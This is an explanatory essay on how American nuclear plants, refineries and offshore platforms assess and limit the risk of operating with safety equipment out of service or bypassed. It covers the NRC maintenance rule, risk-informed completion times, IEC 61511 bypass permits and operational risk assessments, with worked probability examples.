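American nuclear plants, like airlines, have fixed limits on how long they can operate with a single fault. Under a rule that the NRC revised in 1999, the plants must also judge how much risk a maintenance job adds, given everything else that is out of service.

### Limits, required actions and clocks

A reactor's technical specifications contain *limiting conditions for operation*, which set the minimum equipment that must work for the plant to run safely. When a plant does not meet one of these conditions, federal regulations require its owner to either shut the reactor down or follow the remedial steps in the specifications. Each step is called a *required action* and has a *completion time*, the NRC's current term for the allowed time.

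The NRC's *Final Revised Model Safety Evaluation*, a template for approving licence changes, describes a typical case. When one subsystem is inoperable, operators have seven days to restore it. If they miss that deadline, they must bring the plant to hot standby within six hours and to cold shutdown within 36, both counted from the same moment. In hot standby, the reactor has stopped but its cooling water is still hot. If operators restore the subsystem before the plant reaches cold shutdown, they can call off the shutdown.

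The regulations do not specify time limits in hours or days. According to the *Risk-Managed Technical Specifications (RMTS) Guidelines* (2003) from EPRI, the American power industry's research institute, the limits were set when each plant was licensed, based on operating experience and engineering judgement about how long a repair should reasonably take.

The specifications also restrict *mode changes*, such as going from shutdown to power. Otherwise, a plant with a broken pump could start up and run during the time allowed for repair. The NRC's standard specifications let operators start up with required equipment inoperable only in limited circumstances. For example, they may do so if the required actions would let the plant run that way indefinitely. They may also do so if staff have assessed the risk and taken any necessary precautions, but the standard text doesn't allow this for emergency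 diesel generators. The restriction doesn't prevent operators from shutting down.

### How "should" became "shall"

In the late 1980s, NRC inspectors visited every American nuclear plant and found that staff commonly scheduled maintenance without considering its risk. In response, the NRC wrote in its 1991 maintenance rule that plants "should" take into account an assessment of all the equipment that was out of service.

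Meanwhile, plants were doing more maintenance at power. Callan (1998), in *Proposed Revision to 10 CFR 50.65(a)(3) to Require Licensees to Perform Safety*, linked this partly to the deregulation of electricity prices, which rewarded plants for shortening their refuelling shutdowns. Some plants worked on one train of one system at a time. Others took out equipment in several systems at once, provided they stayed within the technical specifications. Senior NRC managers who visited plants in 1994 found that planners, shift staff and management didn't understand which combinations were dangerous. (Japanese plants have traditionally saved most of this work for shutdowns, though the industry there has been working towards planned maintenance at power too.)

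In 1997 the NRC's commissioners and staff discussed how the word "should" left the assessments optional. Every plant inspected by then had an assessment programme, but the NRC couldn't make plants follow their programmes, and inspectors had found some plants skipping assessments. NEI itself asked the NRC to change "should" to "shall", with immediate effect.

The NRC's 1998 proposal would have required plants to use their assessments to ensure that they never entered "risk-significant configurations". Travers (1999), in *Final Revision to 10 CFR 50.65 to Require Licensees to Perform Assessments*, reported that nearly all of the 34 parties who commented were concerned about this wording. NEI called the terms new and subjective. NRC staff replied that the language came from the agency's own explanation of the 1991 rule, but accepted that readers could take it as a ban on any risky configuration,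 however slight or brief the risk.

They therefore added the word "manage". Under the final text, paragraph (a)(4) of 10 CFR 50.65, a plant "shall assess and manage the increase in risk that may result" from maintenance before starting it. The requirement covers tests and repairs as well as preventive work, and plants may limit the assessment to equipment significant to public safety. The change made the assessment compulsory but removed the proposed prohibition. The rule sets no numerical risk limit.

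NEI had also complained that the new rule overlapped with the technical specifications, since an assessment might rule out something the specifications allowed. Travers answered that the allowed times were partly a response to random failures, and that plants had used them to justify removing equipment on purpose. Plants could use the specifications as the assessment when a single item was out, but not when several were. For complex work, the staff expected a plan that identified which equipment to protect, what to restore first if something else broke, and what to do if the job overran.

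When a plant gets the assessment wrong, the NRC's inspectors grade the error by how much of the added risk the plant missed. A plant that forgets to assess a trivial job therefore faces less serious enforcement than one that overlooks a dangerous combination of jobs.

The rule's wording may change, because in May 2025 President Trump ordered the NRC to revise its regulations wholesale and issue final rules within 18 months.

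### Calculating the added risk

The calculation uses a *probabilistic risk assessment*, a model of how accidents at the plant could develop. Analysts list events that could start an accident, trace the combinations of failures that would then damage the reactor core, and add up the frequencies of these accident sequences. The total is the *core damage frequency*, the expected number of core-damaging accidents per year.

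Suppose a plant loses its connection to the grid once every 25 years, or 0.04 times a year. Its two diesel generators both fail on about 0.0002 of demands, the figure from the earlier worked example for two trains with some shared causes of failure. In 30% of those cases, staff can't restore power or cool the core in time. This sequence then contributes 0.04 × 0.0002 × 0.3, or 0.0000024, to the annual accident frequency. If all other sequences contribute 0.0000076, the baseline is 0.00001 per year, or one accident in 100,000 years.

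To represent a diesel outage, analysts set that diesel's unavailability to one. The plant then depends on the other diesel, whose unavailability is 0.0036. The sequence's frequency rises to about 0.000043 per year, and the total to about 0.00005. While the diesel is out, the plant is five times as likely to have a core-damaging accident on any given day.

The added probability for the whole job also depends on how long it lasts:

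added core damage probability = (frequency in the planned configuration − baseline frequency) × duration

For a 14-day outage, this is (0.00005 − 0.00001) × 14/365, or about 0.0000015. That is 1.5 chances in a million.

The Nuclear Energy Institute's *Industry Guideline for Monitoring the Effectiveness of Maintenance at Nuclear Power Plants* (2015) gives thresholds for judging the result. The last column shows when the example would reach each band.

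| Added core damage probability | Advice in the guideline | Diesel example |
|---|---|---|
| Below 1 in a million | Normal work controls | Jobs of up to 9 days |
| 1 to 10 in a million | Consider factors the numbers omit and take risk management actions | Jobs of 9 to 91 days |
| Above 10 in a million | Do not normally enter voluntarily | Jobs longer than 91 days |

The 14-day job falls in the middle band. The thresholds are ten times stricter for the probability of a large early release, meaning a major escape of radioactive material before people nearby can evacuate.

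If the guideline limited only the total, it would allow very dangerous configurations as long as they were short. At a frequency of 0.01 per year, the plant in the example would be a thousand times as likely as usual to have an accident, yet half an hour would add only about 0.6 in a million to the total. The guideline therefore has a separate threshold for the frequency. It advises plants to think carefully before voluntarily exceeding 0.001 per year, and to exceed it only very briefly and with a detailed understanding of what is causing the risk.

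Using these numbers is one acceptable method, and plants may set their own thresholds. Instead of calculating risk, they may also ask which safety functions a job affects, how many working backups remain, and how likely it is that an accident would require them. Some plants keep a table of combinations that analysts have already evaluated, much like an airline's list. When a single item is out for its normal allowed time, NEI considers it enough to check for unusual outside conditions, such as a storm or an unstable grid.

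### What staff do above the threshold

Most of the guideline's *risk management actions* are ordinary good practice. Managers approve the job and brief the crew on its risks. Workers can shorten the outage by gathering parts beforehand, rehearsing on a mock-up and working around the clock. Planners can also arrange another source of power and postpone switchyard work, as they do when they designate protected equipment.

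NEI acknowledges that the benefits of these actions generally can't be quantified. The procedure is therefore somewhat odd, since a precise-looking calculation triggers measures whose effect nobody calculates. Using the number this way still seems reasonable, because it helps managers decide where to focus their attention, even if it doesn't measure how much that attention helps.

If something else breaks during the job, staff must reassess the new combination, but NEI says that this shouldn't delay anyone who is trying to restore equipment. If they restore the original configuration first, they don't need to do the reassessment. A plant doesn't have to write down the basis for each assessment, provided it follows its documented process. That saves paperwork on small jobs but leaves a later reviewer with less evidence of what staff considered.

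### Letting the calculation set the deadline

Under the (a)(4) rule, the calculation supplements the fixed time limits. With the NRC's approval, a plant can also use the calculation to extend those limits. The resulting limit is called a *risk-informed completion time*.

The original limit remains as the "front stop". If staff need longer, they calculate how long the plant could stay in its present configuration before the added probability of core damage reached 10 in a million. They do the same for a large early release, with a limit of one in a million, and the shorter of the two times applies. The NRC also sets a maximum of 30 days, called the "back stop".

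In the example, the diesel outage adds 0.00004 per year to the core damage frequency, so it would take 91 days to reach the core damage limit. The 30-day cap is much shorter, so it sets the maximum outage. If the plant's front stop is 72 hours, the programme could extend the outage from three days to 30, which would bring the added probability of core damage to about 3.3 in a million. Staff would have to take risk management actions if they expected the job to last more than about nine days, when the added probability passes one-tenth of the limit.

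The deadline moves when the plant changes. Suppose that on day 12 another component fails and the core damage frequency rises to 0.0004 per year. The outage has used 1.3 of the 10 in a million risk it is allowed, and the rest would last only about eight days at the new rate, so the deadline becomes day 20. Staff must calculate the new deadline before a planned change. After an unexpected failure they have at most 12 hours to do so, or less if the front stop is shorter. If the new deadline has already passed, the shutdown clocks start.

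The result also depends heavily on why the diesel is out. The calculation so far assumes that staff removed a healthy machine. If the diesel failed instead, the chance that the other one has also failed rises to 5.4%, as in the earlier example, and the 91 days shrink to less than six. Plants must therefore allow for a common cause if they haven't ruled one out by the front stop.

Operators can't use the programme once a system has lost its safety function, for example when both trains of a two-train system are inoperable. EPRI had likewise ruled out disabling all trains of a key safety function on purpose. A plant also may not voluntarily enter a configuration whose risk exceeds 0.001 per year, whereas the (a)(4) guideline only calls for careful thought before doing so. The draft *Risk-Managed Technical Specifications (RMTS) Guidelines* (Pietrangelo, 2006) explained that a high-risk configuration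 would count as a failure to meet the technical specifications, which triggers a required action.

The NRC suspended its approval of one version of the programme in 2016 after finding problems while reviewing individual plants' applications, and the industry submitted a replacement in 2018. Zoulis (2022) reports in *Expansion and Use of Risk-Informed Process for Evaluations* that by early 2022 only 27 of the 93 American reactors had approval for this programme or for a related one that sorts equipment by its importance to safety. The NRC approved a further revision in December 2023. Three months later, the Technical Specifications Task Force, an industry group, issued *Correction of TSTF-591, Revision 0* (2024) after finding an error in its own proposed text.

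### The risk of shutting down

The main safety argument for flexible deadlines is that shutting down a reactor also carries risks. The fuel keeps producing heat after shutdown, so pumps must keep running, and operators have to take the plant through a series of changes in which something can go wrong. A short deadline may force them to do this while some of the equipment they need is broken.

Beckjord (1994), in *Research Information Letter*, described NRC research that compared the risk of continuing to operate with the risk of shutting down. One case was a boiling-water reactor with three trains of standby service water, which supplies cooling during shutdown. When one or more trains had failed, continuing to operate was about as risky as shutting down. When all three had failed, both options were dangerous, and the least risky course was to stay at power and quickly repair at least one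 train. The existing rule allowed eight hours for a double failure. The research suggested considering two days for multiple failures, with the first day spent finding out whether a quick repair was possible.

This is a good argument against forcing a plant to shut down for a short repair, at least when the broken equipment is needed for shutdown. It is a weaker argument for scheduling a long overhaul at power, because the plant will shut down to refuel anyway and the overhaul can be done then without an extra shutdown. The same research found that the risk of taking a diesel generator out of service was similar at power and in the first days after shutdown, but much lower later in refuelling, when the fuel produced less heat and more water covered it. Beckjord concluded that short jobs could generally go ahead at power, while overhauls and jobs of uncertain length should generally wait for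 refuelling.

The diesel results came from only two plants, and the methods had no built-in analysis of uncertainty. Doing the work during refuelling also has disadvantages, which vary by system. NEI points out that many jobs then compete for the same specialists, and that some systems matter most during shutdown or have more backups available at power. Even so, the 1994 research supports moving work like the example's 14-day diesel job to refuelling, although today's thresholds permit it at power.

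### When the allowed time runs out

Even at a well-run plant, a repair can take longer than the specifications allow. If there isn't time to change the licence, the owner can ask the NRC not to enforce the limit for a short period. The NRC's *Notices of Enforcement Discretion* (2023) sets out the procedure, which reflects the same concern about unnecessary shutdowns. It describes steady operation and cold shutdown as historically the two safest states, and says that moving between them may add risk.

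The owner has to explain what caused the problem, whether it could affect similar equipment, how long the repair and testing will take, and what compensating measures are in place. The added probability of core damage should be no more than 0.0000005 (one in two million), a twentieth of the limit for a risk-informed completion time. In the diesel example, that would allow about four and a half days. The owner can instead make a defensible case without numbers.

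Plant staff normally request the extra time by telephone from the NRC's regional office and headquarters, and the owner must put the request in writing within two working days. The regional administrator decides, with agreement from headquarters. The technical specifications still apply until the NRC answers, so a plant whose time expires before then must begin the required action. Under the guidance, requests for more than five days are expected to be rare, and a separate passage calls for special justification beyond 72 hours.

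The NRC won't grant discretion for planned maintenance, for troubleshooting or for "operational expediency". It also considers whether the owner foresaw the problem and could have applied for a licence change. These restrictions matter because if owners could count on an exception, every allowed time would in effect be longer. Even when the NRC grants discretion, it can still penalise the owner for whatever caused the problem.

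### Routine use and incomplete models

Critics of calculated limits worry that these limits make degraded operation routine. Each job's added risk looks small against its own threshold, and no job is judged by the total. Six 14-day diesel outages in a year would add 9.2 in a million to a baseline annual risk of 10 in a million, nearly doubling it, even though each outage would be within the band the guideline allows.

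Under the guideline, plants that routinely exceed the action thresholds should examine the combined effect. But a planner could split the 14-day job into two one-week jobs, each adding a risk of about 0.8 in a million. Neither job would reach the threshold, though the total added risk would be the same. The check is stricter for plants with risk-informed completion times, which must periodically show that using the extra time has raised the core damage frequency by less than 0.00001 per year and that the total frequency remains below 0.0001 per year. The plant in the example could meet both limits even if its risk almost doubled.

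The growth of maintenance at power was well under way when the NRC adopted the (a)(4) rule, so calculated limits didn't start it. They probably make such maintenance easier to justify, and in many cases that may be the right result. The objection is strongest where a plant treats the threshold as an allowance to use up, even when it could do the work more safely at another time.

More fundamentally, the calculation includes only dangers that analysts have thought of and can assign a probability to. The (a)(4) guideline covers equipment failures, internal floods and internal fires. It generally leaves out earthquakes, and includes severe weather only if it is imminent or likely during the job. The model must also include the links between systems. If it had omitted that Beaver Valley's valve depended on its generator, the calculation would not have shown the danger that the staff missed.

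Errors in accident sequences that don't involve the missing equipment cancel out when the baseline accident frequency is subtracted from the frequency for the planned configuration. The sequences that matter most do involve that equipment, and if the grid fails twice as often as the model assumes, the added risk of the diesel outage doubles too. According to the NRC's template, calculations of this kind are relatively insensitive to most uncertainties because an error tends to affect the baseline and the planned configuration alike, but that reasoning applies only to the first group of sequences.

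An unknown fault in the other diesel could make the estimate much more inaccurate. If something outside the model made that diesel ten times as likely to fail, the 14-day job would add about 16 in a million to the risk, which is above the limit plants should normally stay under, but the computer would still show 1.5 in a million. Testing the other diesel just before the job could reveal some of these faults, while recalculating the risk with the same model would not.

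## Permission case by case: bypassed and impaired safeguards in process plants and offshore

At refineries and chemical plants, staff who want to switch off a safeguard apply for permission for that particular job, and managers at the site decide. These plants have no equivalent of the airlines' master list because each site has its own mix of equipment and hazards. Offshore oil and gas platforms use a similar approval procedure when a safeguard breaks down or no longer performs as well as it should.

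### What a bypass disables

A *safety instrumented function* is an automatic action that puts a process into a safe state without waiting for a person. Deshpande's *Safety Instrumented Bypass Management* gives the example of a petrol tank that could overflow, as one did at the Buncefield fuel depot in England in 2005. If someone routes a delivery to the wrong tank, a sensor detects the high level. A safety computer called a logic solver compares the reading with a preset limit and closes a valve on the filling line. If the function has only one of each part, losing any one part disables it.

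A *bypass* deliberately stops the function from acting. Staff usually apply it with a key switch or software command. *Managing the Defeat of Safety Instrumented System Trips and Alarms*, a guide from the insurance broker Marsh, notes that people can also bypass the function physically, by disconnecting the sensor or clamping the valve.

Without a bypass, testing the tank's sensor would close the valve and interrupt the delivery, and a faulty sensor could do the same at any time. A furnace that trips on low flow could also never start without a bypass, because the flow begins at zero.

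Roche and Summers write in *The SIS Just Broke! What Now?* that the safest response to a failed safety system is to put the equipment it protects into a safe state, and that testing is inherently safer when the process is shut down. A company that bypasses a safety function while the plant is running accepts more risk, usually to keep producing.

### The conditions in IEC 61511

IEC 61511, the international standard for these systems in the process industries, allows a plant to keep running during a bypass only under certain conditions. Elliott's *A bypass by any name is risky. Time for a rethink?*, a paper promoting Schneider Electric's bypass software, reproduces the main clauses. Under clause 16.2.4, a hazard analysis must have determined that compensating measures are in place and reduce the risk adequately. Clause 16.2.3 requires limits on how the plant operates during the bypass, including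 how long the bypass may last. Operators must also have procedures to follow before and during the bypass, and before removing it.

The plant must therefore either show that its substitute protection is adequate or stop. But the clause doesn't define "adequate", so whether the protection qualifies depends on how much risk the company has decided to tolerate. The company also chooses the maximum duration.

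Other clauses require designers to minimise the need for bypasses while hazards are present and to protect bypass switches from unauthorised use, for example with keys or passwords. A note suggests enforcing time limits and capping the number of simultaneous bypasses, but this is only advice.

### A permit from request to removal

Deshpande describes the bypass procedure at TOTAL's Port Arthur refinery in Texas. Suppose an operator there thinks the petrol tank's level sensor is giving false readings. Before bypassing it, the operator must confirm the fault from other evidence, since a high reading may mean the tank really is nearly full. The procedure forbids a bypass if nobody knows what is causing the process upset.

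The request form records the sensor, the reason for the bypass, the equipment it affects, and whether it would leave any equipment without pressure relief. Staff then look up the safety function in a database the refinery built for this purpose. The entry describes the accident the function prevents, the other safeguards against that accident, and suitable compensating measures. The refinery collected these measures from experienced operators and checked them with the operators' supervisors. Operators use the entry to make sure that the other safeguards still work.

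For the tank, staff might check that the delivery is going to the right place and will fit in the remaining space. During filling, they can check that the level rises as fast as expected from the flow rate.

A supervisor signs to confirm that the measures are in place. The form also lets an operator sign for the shift supervisor if the supervisor knows about the bypass and has agreed to it, but this leaves less evidence that a second person examined the case. Whoever installs the bypass records where and how they installed it. The form stays at the control panel, and each shift tells the next about the bypass. After 60 hours, or five shifts, someone must authorise "extended use" or the refinery must find a longer-term solution.

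Removing a bypass also needs care, because if the sensor still reads high, the valve will close as soon as the function is active again. Elliott recommends software that blocks removal in that situation. Deshpande's form has no space for a signature on removal, whereas Marsh wants signatures from both the person who removes the bypass and the senior person on shift. Those signatures show only that the bypass is off. A return-to-service check would also confirm that a high level closes the valve.

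The refinery doesn't require a risk assessment form for bypasses during start-up. Deshpande reasons that the function has already tripped and that the start-up procedure provides extra monitoring. This is reasonable if the procedure contains those measures. Marsh recommends writing the measures into the procedure in advance, along with the step that removes the bypass, and having operators record each step as they complete it.

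### The risk during a 24-hour bypass

Suppose the petrol reaches the trip level once every ten years, and the function fails to stop the flow one time in 100. On average, the tank overflows once in 1,000 years. During a bypass, the tank overflows every time the petrol reaches the trip level, unless something else prevents it. If an operator assigned to watch the level and close a valve by hand fails one time in ten, they prevent nine out of ten of these overflows.

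| Protection | Average time between overflows at this rate | Chance of an overflow in 24 hours | Compared with normal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Function working | 1,000 years | 1 in 365,000 | 1 |
| Function bypassed, no substitute | 10 years | 1 in 3,650 | 100 times |
| Function bypassed, operator watching | 100 years | 1 in 36,500 | 10 times |

The same bypass looks much less serious in the annual figures. One day without a substitute raises the year's risk of an overflow by about 27%, and one day with the operator as the substitute raises it by about 2.5%. As with maintenance at nuclear plants, a limit on annual risk alone could allow a very dangerous day. *Safety System Impairments and the Need to Manage Peak Risk* therefore recommends using annual risk to limit how long an impairment lasts, and peak risk to decide what temporary protection it needs.

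Staff can also reduce the number of demands. If they don't fill the tank that day, a misrouted delivery is almost the only way it could overflow, and locking the inlet valve shut would prevent that.

### When the operator is already a safeguard

The tenfold improvement depends on the operator being an additional safeguard. Deshpande's tank already has a high-level alarm, and an operator is supposed to stop the flow when it sounds. If deliveries go to the wrong tank once a year and the operator stops nine out of ten of them, the petrol reaches the trip level only once in ten years.

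By the time it does, the operator has already missed the alarm or responded wrongly. If the compensating measure is for the same operator to watch the same level, they have to catch a problem they have just missed. An operator who is busy with an emergency elsewhere, or who trusts a stuck gauge, could easily miss it again. If the operator missed nine out of ten of these cases, the risk during the bypass would be 90 times normal.

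A second operator with a separate gauge would be a better substitute, though a common-cause failure could still defeat both people.

The Health and Safety Executive (HSE), Britain's workplace safety regulator, limits how much risk reduction a company can claim for an operator's response. Under HSE's *Operator Response within Instrumented Safety Functions*, a company can claim that an alarm relying on an operator's response reduces risk by a factor of up to 10, as a "low integrity" function. A company that claims more must meet the standard for safety instrumented systems. If a company counted the same operator as both the response to the alarm and the substitute for the automatic trip, it would in effect be claiming a factor of 100 for one person.

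Even a factor of 10 needs justification. Ed Marszal, who has worked on the American standards committee in this field since 1994, said in a Kenexis podcast that a human substitute has to know which measurement to watch, at what value to act, and what to do. The company must also consider whether the operator has enough time. If a tank would overflow 10 minutes after reaching the trip level and its manual valve is a 15-minute walk away, the operator provides no protection.

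Companies may not have checked any of this. In *Understanding and managing the non-technical elements of the major accident barrier model* (2025), the HSE inspectors Bunn, Dunford and Marshall reported that British offshore companies generally lacked performance standards for the tasks people carry out as part of a safeguard. Without such a standard, a failure rate of one in ten is only an assumption.

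### Setting the maximum duration

Marszal recommends basing the time limit on the repair time, often 72 hours, that engineers assumed when they calculated the function's reliability. According to Marszal, the 72 hours were chosen so that repair of a device that fails at 5:30 p.m. on a Friday could wait for Monday's day shift.

Bridges and Massello (2025), in *Using IE and IPL Failure Rates to Establish Maximum Out of Service*, instead calculate a limit from the average risk over a year. If a safeguard normally fails with probability *p* and staff bypass it for a fraction *f* of the year, its average failure probability is:

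*f* + *p*(1 − *f*)

The first term is *f* because a bypassed safeguard is certain to fail. Bridges and Massello allow the average to rise to about 3.2 times its normal value, which is halfway to a tenfold increase on a logarithmic scale. For a safeguard that fails one time in 100, this limits *f* to about 0.022, or eight days a year. The limit is 80 days for a safeguard that fails one time in ten and 19 hours for one that fails one time in 1,000. More reliable safeguards have shorter limits because the plant loses more protection when they are off.

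They suggest that a company could agree these limits in advance and then skip the separate risk assessment for short bypasses. At one client site with about 1,000 staff, they found that assessing changes of all kinds was overwhelming the people qualified to do it. They also found that assessments of bypasses and postponed inspections were often far too cautious or far too optimistic.

A fixed limit would make decisions more consistent, but it wouldn't protect the plant during the bypass. The calculation assumes that nothing replaces the safeguard, so the petrol tank could spend eight days at 100 times its normal risk. A plant that relied on the limit alone would not meet clause 16.2.4, which also requires compensating measures. The plant could save the same effort more safely by preparing those measures in advance too, as the Port Arthur refinery did with its database.

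### Offshore impairments that nobody planned

A *safety case* is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. Offshore operators in Australia and Britain must have one for each facility. Britain introduced this requirement after the Piper Alpha platform disaster of 1988. The safety case identifies the critical safeguards, and each has a *performance standard*, such as the amount of water a fire pump must deliver. According to the *Operational Risk Assessment Guidance Note* (2025) from NOPSEMA, Australia's offshore safety regulator, an operator that keeps operating with an impaired safeguard and without adequate additional controls may breach its safety case.

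*Operational risk assessment* is the procedure for deciding what to do when a safeguard falls below its performance standard. The trade association Oil & Gas UK published guidance on it in January 2012. Its policy manager, Bob Lauder, wrote in Energy Voice that HSE specialists had commented on drafts and that HSE intended to use the document in its inspections. NOPSEMA then adapted the British text with permission. Because the British and Australian procedures share a source, their similarity is not independent evidence that the method works. Oil & Gas UK's successor, OEUK, publishes the current British edition, *Operational Risk Assessment (ORA)*, which also covers how to monitor temporary controls.

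If a routine test shows that one of a platform's fire pumps delivers only 70% of the required flow, the installation manager has to decide at once whether to stop or limit the affected work, or to continue with temporary controls. NOPSEMA suggests asking when the pump would be needed, how to make that less likely, what could replace the lost flow, and how well the replacement would work in a real fire. If the manager isn't confident of the answers, the affected work should stop until a fuller assessment is complete. A decision to continue needs clear, written reasons.

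A team then carries out the assessment, and it should include engineers who know the equipment and some of the workers exposed to the danger. The team first estimates the risk as if there were no temporary controls. Finding that a fire is unlikely doesn't justify continuing unless effective controls are in place.

The team works down the usual hierarchy of controls. It first considers shutting down the affected equipment, then an engineered replacement such as a temporary pump, then restrictions such as a ban on welding and other hot work. The last resort is having people do the job of the failed equipment. The team must record why it rejected any stronger option. It must also check that the chosen controls are available and reliable, which may mean bringing a scheduled test forward.

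More serious risks need more senior approval, so an onshore operations manager may have to approve a case that the installation manager can't. The approval has an expiry date, and the operator must restore the pump by then. Until the operator does so, everyone affected needs to know about the impairment, including each new shift and crew.

NOPSEMA warns operators not to use the assessment to justify a decision they have already made to keep operating. This is hard to enforce because the assessors work for the company that would lose production by stopping, and a biased assessment can look much like an honest one. The record of rejected options at least gives an auditor something specific to question.

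### Writing impairments into the safety case

Many failures are easy to foresee. NOPSEMA's examples include the loss of a fire pump, a lifeboat, an emergency shutdown valve or a barrier in a well. It recommends that operators analyse these failures in advance and give the installation manager a rule for each one. An operator can also include the rules in the safety case that it submits to the regulator.

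For a platform with two fire pumps, a rule might allow production to continue for seven days with one pump out of service, provided staff test the other pump and nobody does hot work or opens pipes containing oil or gas. If both pumps fail, the rule might require a shutdown. Such rules set conditions for operating with a reduced safety margin, much as an airline's minimum equipment list does.

NOPSEMA expects early planning to produce better decisions, for much the same reasons that support the airlines' lists. Early planning also helps operators commercially, because an operator without a prepared rule may have to shut down while it works out what to do, and may have to submit a revised safety case. Operators therefore have a reason to write lenient rules, but the regulator can examine those rules before anyone relies on them.

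Australia recommends that operators plan in advance for impaired safety systems, but does not require it. In Norway, rules published by the offshore safety regulator, Havtil, require operators to decide in advance how they will compensate for an impaired safety system and to act as quickly as possible when an impairment occurs.

A rule written in advance can't cover everything else that might be wrong when it is used. NOPSEMA therefore requires staff to reassess the planned controls before using them, in case other safeguards are also impaired.

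### Several acceptable risks at once

Assessing impairments one at a time can miss a serious danger, even if each assessment is correct. Suppose gas detectors, shutdown valves and water sprays each fail independently one time in ten, so a gas leak gets past all three one time in 1,000. If each then deteriorates until it fails one time in two, assessing each separately would show a fivefold increase in risk. Together, the three impairments increase the risk 125-fold, and one leak in eight would get past all three safeguards.

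OEUK's *Cumulative Risk Guidelines* note that managing each deviation individually may not control their combined risk, and they count overdue maintenance as a deviation. Energy Voice reported that HSE had issued an improvement notice to CNR International, which had delayed 36,000 hours of North Sea maintenance. HSE was concerned that operating risk might increase on three platforms.

Compensating measures can also conflict. One assessment may rely on an operator to patrol with a portable gas detector, a second on someone to stand by a fire pump, and a third on someone to watch a tank level. Each measure is reasonable on its own, but one operator cannot do all three at once. An older assessment may also depend on a safeguard that has since failed. NOPSEMA asks teams to review the other assessments in force, particularly those that rely on people, and to consider whether staff could carry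 out all the measures in an emergency.

Staff need an up-to-date record of every impaired safeguard. Marsh recommends a single register in the control room, which operators compare with the indicator lights and key switches and review at each shift change. *Guidance for barrier management in the petroleum industry* (Hauge and Øien, 2016) describes a status panel that shows the condition of a facility's safeguards, so planners can check it before approving work. Both tools depend on someone noticing the impairment, so neither would show a hidden fault.

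Marsh also suggests capping the number of simultaneous bypasses and listing combinations that staff must never use. A cap is easy to enforce but crude, because four bypasses on unrelated equipment may matter less than two that affect the same hazard. Bridges and Massello give a more precise rule, that staff should never bypass two safeguards against the same accident at once. If two independent functions each fail one time in 100, bypassing both makes the accident 10,000 times as likely.

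Bridges and Massello's rule doesn't fully control the annual risk, however. The simplest version of their scheme lets staff bypass each safeguard once a year, even if they have already bypassed others. If each of the two functions had its own eight-day bypass at a different time, the annual risk of the accident would be more than five times normal, which exceeds the 3.2-fold increase the rule allows for either one alone.

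### Temporary states that become permanent

A time limit achieves little if staff can keep extending it. Bridges and Massello ask what would prevent an extension once a company has allowed the first bypass. A case in Marsh's guide shows the danger of leaving a safeguard disabled. At the Grangemouth refinery in Scotland in 1987, high-pressure hydrogen broke through into a vessel and ruptured it, causing an explosion that killed one person. An automatic trip should have closed a valve when the liquid level upstream fell too low, but someone had disconnected the trip several years earlier.

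Each uneventful extension can make the next one seem safer. AIChE warns that bypasses without consequences can give staff a false sense of security. In the petrol tank example, a bypass lasting a year would have about a 90% chance of meeting no demand. Staff would probably see nothing go wrong, even with no substitute protection, so they would learn very little about the risk.

One remedy is to make an extension harder to obtain than the original permission. Marsh recommends ending routine bypasses within the shift or working day. For other bypasses, it recommends a maximum of, ideally, between one and four weeks. After that, the company should treat the bypass as a temporary change to the plant, which requires a review by several disciplines and approval from safety specialists. If staff already know the repair will take longer, they should start with that process.

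The Port Arthur procedure is weaker at first, because a shift supervisor can authorise both the original bypass and its extension. The form sets no maximum length for the extension. But once the extension expires, the refinery must implement a long-term strategy that provides equivalent protection, such as a modification to the plant.

NOPSEMA generally discourages operators from renewing an assessment and moving the repair date, which it calls "re-setting the clock". If an operator doesn't intend to restore a safeguard within a "relatively short" period, it must revise its safety case. The guidance doesn't define that period in days, and the test depends on what the operator intends. An operator that keeps expecting a spare part next month could therefore treat a long impairment as temporary.

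Managers can look for this pattern in the records. Marsh recommends counting extensions, overdue removals and repeated bypasses of the same equipment. Counting repeated bypasses would catch staff who remove a bypass and immediately reapply it to restart the time limit.

Kenexis' *SIS bypass activity metrics* suggests comparing the number of bypasses with what the designers assumed. Suppose a plant has 100 safety instruments, each of which fails once in 20 years and takes three days to repair. Repairs should then account for about 15 days of bypass a year, so on most days no instrument should be bypassed for repair. If a manager regularly finds three repair bypasses in force, the instruments are failing more often than the designers assumed, or staff are taking far longer to fix them.

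## What inspections and operating records show

American nuclear plants are a good place to look for evidence about entry checks because their owners must report significant failures and the NRC inspects how they plan maintenance. In the 1990s, hidden faults contributed to many serious events at these plants, and the plants got better at assessing planned outages. It is much harder to show that better assessments reduced hidden faults.

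### Hidden errors in serious events

The NRC's *Review of Findings for Human Performance Contribution to Risk in Operating Events* (2002) counted the mistakes behind serious events at American reactors. A team at a national laboratory in Idaho selected events from 1992 to 1997 in which the probability of core damage, given everything that had failed, was at least one in 100,000. The team added two later events that seemed relevant, bringing the total to 48. It then set aside 11 in which human error had played no direct part and analysed the other 37.

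The team found 270 errors. Of these, 220 (81%) were *latent errors*, mistakes made before the event that had no apparent effect until it happened. The other 50 were *active errors*, which set off the event or occurred while staff were responding to it. Every event involved at least one latent error.

This ratio is easy to misread because latent errors can build up over many years, while staff have only minutes or hours to make mistakes during an emergency. The sample also contains only events that became serious, so it leaves out latent errors that somebody caught in time. Some latent errors, such as poor training, are not a loss of protection in themselves.

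The team didn't ask which latent errors an entry check could have caught, but its categories allow a rough estimate.

| Area of work | Latent errors | What an entry check might catch |
|---|---|---|
| Design and design changes | 67 | Mismatches between equipment and its documents (15) |
| Maintenance | 54 | Faulty maintenance (28) and inadequate testing afterwards (6) |
| Acting on known problems and warnings | 33 | Known defects that nobody had corrected (12) |
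| Operations | 31 | Little |
| Writing procedures | 25 | Little |
| Management and supervision | 10 | Little |

The errors in the last column add up to 61, or 28% of the latent errors. The share that checks would catch is probably lower, because a short test can miss faulty maintenance. On the other hand, most of the errors were too minor to cause an event alone, so catching a quarter of the errors might have prevented more than a quarter of the events.

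At the South Texas plant, staff made mistakes in a task they performed on both emergency diesel generators, which left both unavailable. Testing one diesel before working on the other could have revealed this kind of fault. At Wolf Creek in Kansas in 1996, ice crystals formed at the plant's cooling water intake and froze its screens. The warming line that should have prevented this had design errors, which a pump test on a mild day would not have revealed. The Wolf Creek event had the highest calculated risk of any in the study, about a one in 190 chance of core damage.

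The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards' *SECY-00-0053, NRC Program on Human Performance in Nuclear Power Plant Safety* (2000) had already reported the four-to-one ratio as a preliminary result. The committee, which advises the NRC, wanted to know how much these errors affected the risk of an accident. The Idaho team modelled 23 of the events to find out, but its rule for attributing failures to human error was coarse. It asked five broad questions about each failed component, such as whether inadequate maintenance or testing had made the failure more likely, and attributed the whole failure to human error if any answer was yes.

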